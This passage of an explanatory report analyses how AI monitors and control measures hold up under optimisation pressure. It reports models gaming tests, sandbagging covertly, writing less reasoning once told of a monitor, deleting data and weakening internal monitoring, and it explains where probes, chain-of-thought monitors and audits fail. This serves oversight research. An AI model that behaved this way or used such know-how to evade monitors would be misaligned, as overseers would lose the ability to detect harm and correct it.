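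The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model and did as well on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, while 35 came from inserting its corrections into the answer as it wrote and 13 from the corrections resolving errors. An overseer who switched off the probes after training, believing the model had learned to be accurate, would therefore lose most of the benefit.

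A probe that reads the model being trained is more fragile. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a fixed probe, the model's activations for harmful answers crossed the probe's boundary within the first five training steps. A new probe fitted after each update could still pick out the harmful answers, so in these tests the information was still in the activations, but in a form the old probe couldn't detect.

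Some of this movement happens even when nobody trains against the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model during ordinary training on coding tasks. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each stage avoided about half of that decline, with the score falling only to 0.792. An overseer therefore can't conclude from an old probe's decline alone that the agent has learned to evade it.

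How the probe's score enters training may also matter. If the training method can calculate how each parameter affects the score, it can adjust the parameters to lower it. If the method only receives the score as a number attached to a finished answer, it has much less information about how to change it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Fel and colleagues in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable when the score was used in this second way. Together with Cundy and Gleave's results, this suggests that putting a probe in the reward can be safe under favourable conditions, but developers have to confirm it each time with evidence that doesn't come from the probe.

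### Keeping the versions that pass

A version of GPT-6 Astra has to pass a set of alignment tests before OpenAI makes it broadly available inside the company. This precaution is sensible, but it can also act as selection. If a version fails, developers will normally change the training and try again, and they may stop at the first version that passes.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent. None of them behaves any better than the others, but each has a 5% chance of being much harder to monitor for some accidental reason, such as writing less in its reasoning. The chance that at least one is harder to monitor is

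$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A developer who kept the version the monitor flagged least would then probably choose one that is hard to monitor, even though the monitor had not affected any reward.

METR (2026) raised this concern after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's monitoring, since worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. METR could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. It added that settling this question requires deep access to the company's internal systems, so outsiders can't do it with ordinary pre-release tests.

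An overseer can still tell whether a fall in flags is good news if it has evidence that played no part in choosing the model, such as random audits. The fall is good news if the audits also find harm less often. If they find as much harm as before, or more, METR's concern is justified.

### Whether models can control their own reasoning

An agent that knows about a monitor can evade it only if it can change what the monitor reads. In 2026, researchers measured this ability with more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. A model's controllability is the share of these instructions it follows. A low score is good for the overseer because it suggests the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning.

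Early results were reassuring because models had little control over their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives control scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for the 13 models tested. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most models scored below 10%. The same models followed 38% to 69% of comparable instructions about their final answers. GPT-5.2 was told not to use the word "XOR", noticed that it had already written it, and then used it four more times.

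Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made the models worse at controlling their reasoning. One open model's score on this ability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models about a monitor raised their scores by at most four percentage points. The researchers didn't know why the scores were so low, and OpenAI warned that the scores might not stay low.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often three models followed instructions in chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed 1.7% of the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests. Control still became much worse over long stretches of reasoning.

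Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, reversing the earlier pattern. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant grading of the reasoning did not cause the rise, so the rule against such grading was apparently not enough to prevent it. The company also doubts that architectural changes were responsible. Outside experts quoted by Fortune (2026) were nevertheless alarmed by the design. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

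### Measuring monitorability

Controllability measures what a model could do to its reasoning. Monitorability measures what a monitor can learn from the reasoning in practice. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe OpenAI's tests. In some of them, the researchers give a model a hint and a monitor has to tell whether the hint changed its answer. Others require the monitor to identify the steps a model took, or to predict whether it cheated. The main score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also calculates it, is

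$$\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The example's monitor would score 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 0. The score is a poor guide to the number of false alarms when harm is rare. If the false-alarm rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the score would only fall to 0.78, but the overseer would have 10,000 more false alarms to handle every week.

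Changes in monitorability are also hard to measure. In one of OpenAI's earlier tests, monitorability seemed to fall late in training. The test gave the model a hint designed to make it answer badly, and the monitor had to recognise when the hint had worked. By the end of training, the hint had nearly stopped working. Many of the cases that seemed to show its influence were ordinary mistakes, so in those cases there was no influence for the monitor to detect.

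Guan and colleagues solved this by splitting the model's answers to each question into two groups, using one to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other to score the monitor. The apparent decline then disappeared, and too few valid cases remained late in training to report a result.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) assessed whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. But the method measures how models reason by default, and the researchers say it can't replace tests in which a model tries to evade the monitor.

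### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the corrected method for Astra and still found a substantial decline. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought and one that read everything both did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read only the actions did better on Astra.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The difference shrank when OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two kinds of test. For example, when a hint changed Astra's answer, the reasoning sometimes gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the hint.

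OpenAI also tested Astra under instructions to misbehave. The table shows the share of successful misbehaviour that monitors caught. In the sandbagging tests, where the model did badly on purpose, the monitor that read everything was OpenAI's general first-layer monitor, which was not designed to detect sandbagging.

| Test | Monitor reading only the reasoning | Monitor reading everything |
|---|---|---|
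| Attack on a forbidden target, no mention of a monitor | 100% | 100% |
| The same attack, after telling Astra about the monitor | Substantially lower | 100% |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions, told to avoid detection | Under 11% | Close to 0% |
| Sandbagging on coding tasks, told to avoid detection | 0% | 2.1% |

The attack left obvious evidence in the actions, so a monitor that could read them didn't need to see the reasoning. Sandbagging leaves no such evidence, because a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. On the multiple-choice questions, a reasoning monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging under the same instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

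Another worrying result in the second row is that mentioning the monitor was enough to make Astra write much less, even though OpenAI had told it to carry out the attack but not to hide it. Some of its attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning. Mentioning a monitor did not have this effect in the sandbagging tests.

Other tests found limits to what Astra can hide. When OpenAI gave it difficult mathematics to do secretly during a coding task, a monitor that read everything always detected it. In a sabotage test on a copy of OpenAI's systems, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor designed for that test, though it sometimes kept the production system from raising its most urgent alert. OpenAI infers that Astra can't yet hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text, so the main risk is harm that needs little written reasoning.

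Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out any reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimates that Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that take people 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol can solve ones that take people 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high. The institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

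Meanwhile, Astra's behaviour appeared to improve. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra and had its monitor grade the results. The monitor raised 73 flags for serious misbehaviour by Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. A 53% fall in the monitor's recall between the two models would have produced the same figures without any improvement in behaviour.

A real improvement is still the better explanation for at least part of the fall. The serious cases included deleting data and switching off monitoring, which leave evidence in the actions, and actions were the only thing that had become easier to monitor. However, Astra mentioned more often that it might be in a test (9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8%). When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned this, the fall was about 57%. But that removes only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion,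 and Astra writes down less.

OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced results of this kind. Astra could also distort tests of monitorability, since the monitor caught a smaller share of its cheating when Astra was told to be less monitorable. The same instruction made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors can fail outside tests too. In October 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents doing routine coding had weakened the company's monitoring.

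### Full checks under the same pressure

An overseer could instead train the agent on the results of full checks. These contain far fewer mistakes for the agent to learn to exploit, but training would still reward it for exploiting any flaws in the specification used for the checks.

A sound proof checker accepts no false proof, however many attempts an agent makes. But if developers reward an agent for producing proofs, training can still favour programs that exploit gaps in the specification. The guard described earlier has rules that cover 60 of the example's 100 harmful actions, and it stops 57 of those. If training replaced those 60 with harmful actions that no rule covers, the guard would stop none, even though its proof would still be valid.

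METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the effect can be when tests define success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often passed the tests by exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking the task's rules, for example by obtaining information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

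| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. The first row uses METR's standard method, which counts every undetected cheat as a success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high for honest work. The middle interval is so wide because excluding cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks.

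A test suite that is demanding for an agent trying to solve the task can therefore be a poor check on an agent looking for other ways to pass. Someone has to examine how the agent passed, and having a monitor read the whole trajectory is one of the cheaper ways to do this.

### The example with a weaker monitor

Suppose optimisation against the monitor lowers its recall in the example service from 80% to 20%, while the agent still takes 100 harmful actions a week and the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Each week, the monitor now flags 20 harmful actions and the same 9,999 harmless ones.

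| | Recall 80% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly cost of the monitor and full checks on its flags | $101,790 | $101,190 |
| Harmful actions found | 79.2 | 19.8 |
| Cost per harmful action found | $1,285 | $5,111 |
| Cost of each further one among unflagged actions | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| Harmful actions found by a 5% audit of unflagged actions | 1 | 4 |
| Loss needed to deter the agent, as a multiple of its gain | 1.25 | 4.2 |

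The weekly bill falls by only $600, but the overseer now catches a quarter as many harmful actions. Checking a flag is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful action would do more than about $5,100 of damage, compared with $1,300 before. The unflagged actions now include 80 harmful ones instead of 20, so under the escalation rule an overseer should check everything once a harmful action would do about $125,000 of damage, not $500,000. Together, these changes make the monitor useful over a much narrower range of damage.

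The last row includes the 5% audit. The probability of detecting a harmful action is 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 24%, so the penalty has to be 4.2 times the gain, compared with about 5.1 times without the audit. When recall was 80%, the audit reduced this multiple only from 1.26 to 1.25, so audits contribute much more to deterrence when the monitor is weak.

The audit would also reveal the problem fairly quickly. If recall were still 80%, the audit would find four or more harmful actions in less than 2% of weeks, so finding four in one week would be good reason to investigate. An overseer who looked only at the monitor would see confirmed cases fall from 79 to 20 and might mistake the drop for an improvement.

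### What the overseer can do, and what it costs

The most direct protection is to keep at least one monitor out of training. OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on its models' reasoning, and METR gave this as one reason to trust the company's monitoring results. The drawback is that developers can't simply penalise the misbehaviour this monitor detects. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, dropping the penalty would have meant more cheating and fewer honest solutions.

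Developers can instead use the monitor's findings to fix the cause of the cheating. During the same project, OpenAI's staff noticed two ways of cheating that affected nearly all the training environments, and they fixed the faults that allowed the cheating. This takes more work than adding a penalty, and it fixes only what the monitor can find. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that developers need software to confirm that graders can't read what they aren't supposed to.

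Even if a monitor is kept out of the reward, developers can still select agents that evade it, and agents can still become aware of it. To address selection, developers can use one monitor to choose between versions of an agent and a second only to estimate how much harm remains. The second monitor has to catch harm that the first misses, or both will approve the same bad version. It also loses its value if developers keep retraining until its results look better.

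Changing the monitor can restore some of the lost recall, as the refitted probes did. Each new monitor needs fresh examples of harmful and harmless behaviour from the current agent, and someone has to label them without relying on the old monitor. Setting the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate takes at least 299 harmless cases, as calculated earlier. A new monitor also can't find evidence that no longer exists. If an agent has stopped writing down its reasoning, for example, the overseer has to check its actions, activations or external logs instead.

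Random audits are harder to optimise against because the choice of which actions to audit doesn't depend on the monitor. With a recall of 20%, an audit rate of 1.25% would find about one harmful action a week for about $124,000, a quarter of the cost of 5% audits. The overseer can therefore start with a low rate and raise it if audits start finding more harmful actions. Audits can still miss sandbagging, as monitors do.

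More full checks give the best protection for actions that can't be undone. Checking all the example's actions costs $10 million a week, regardless of the monitor's recall. If developers also use the results as rewards, they have to budget for keeping the specification up to date, which the $10 price of a full check doesn't include. After each round of training, someone needs to study the work that passed, look for harm the specification doesn't cover, and revise the specification to cover it.
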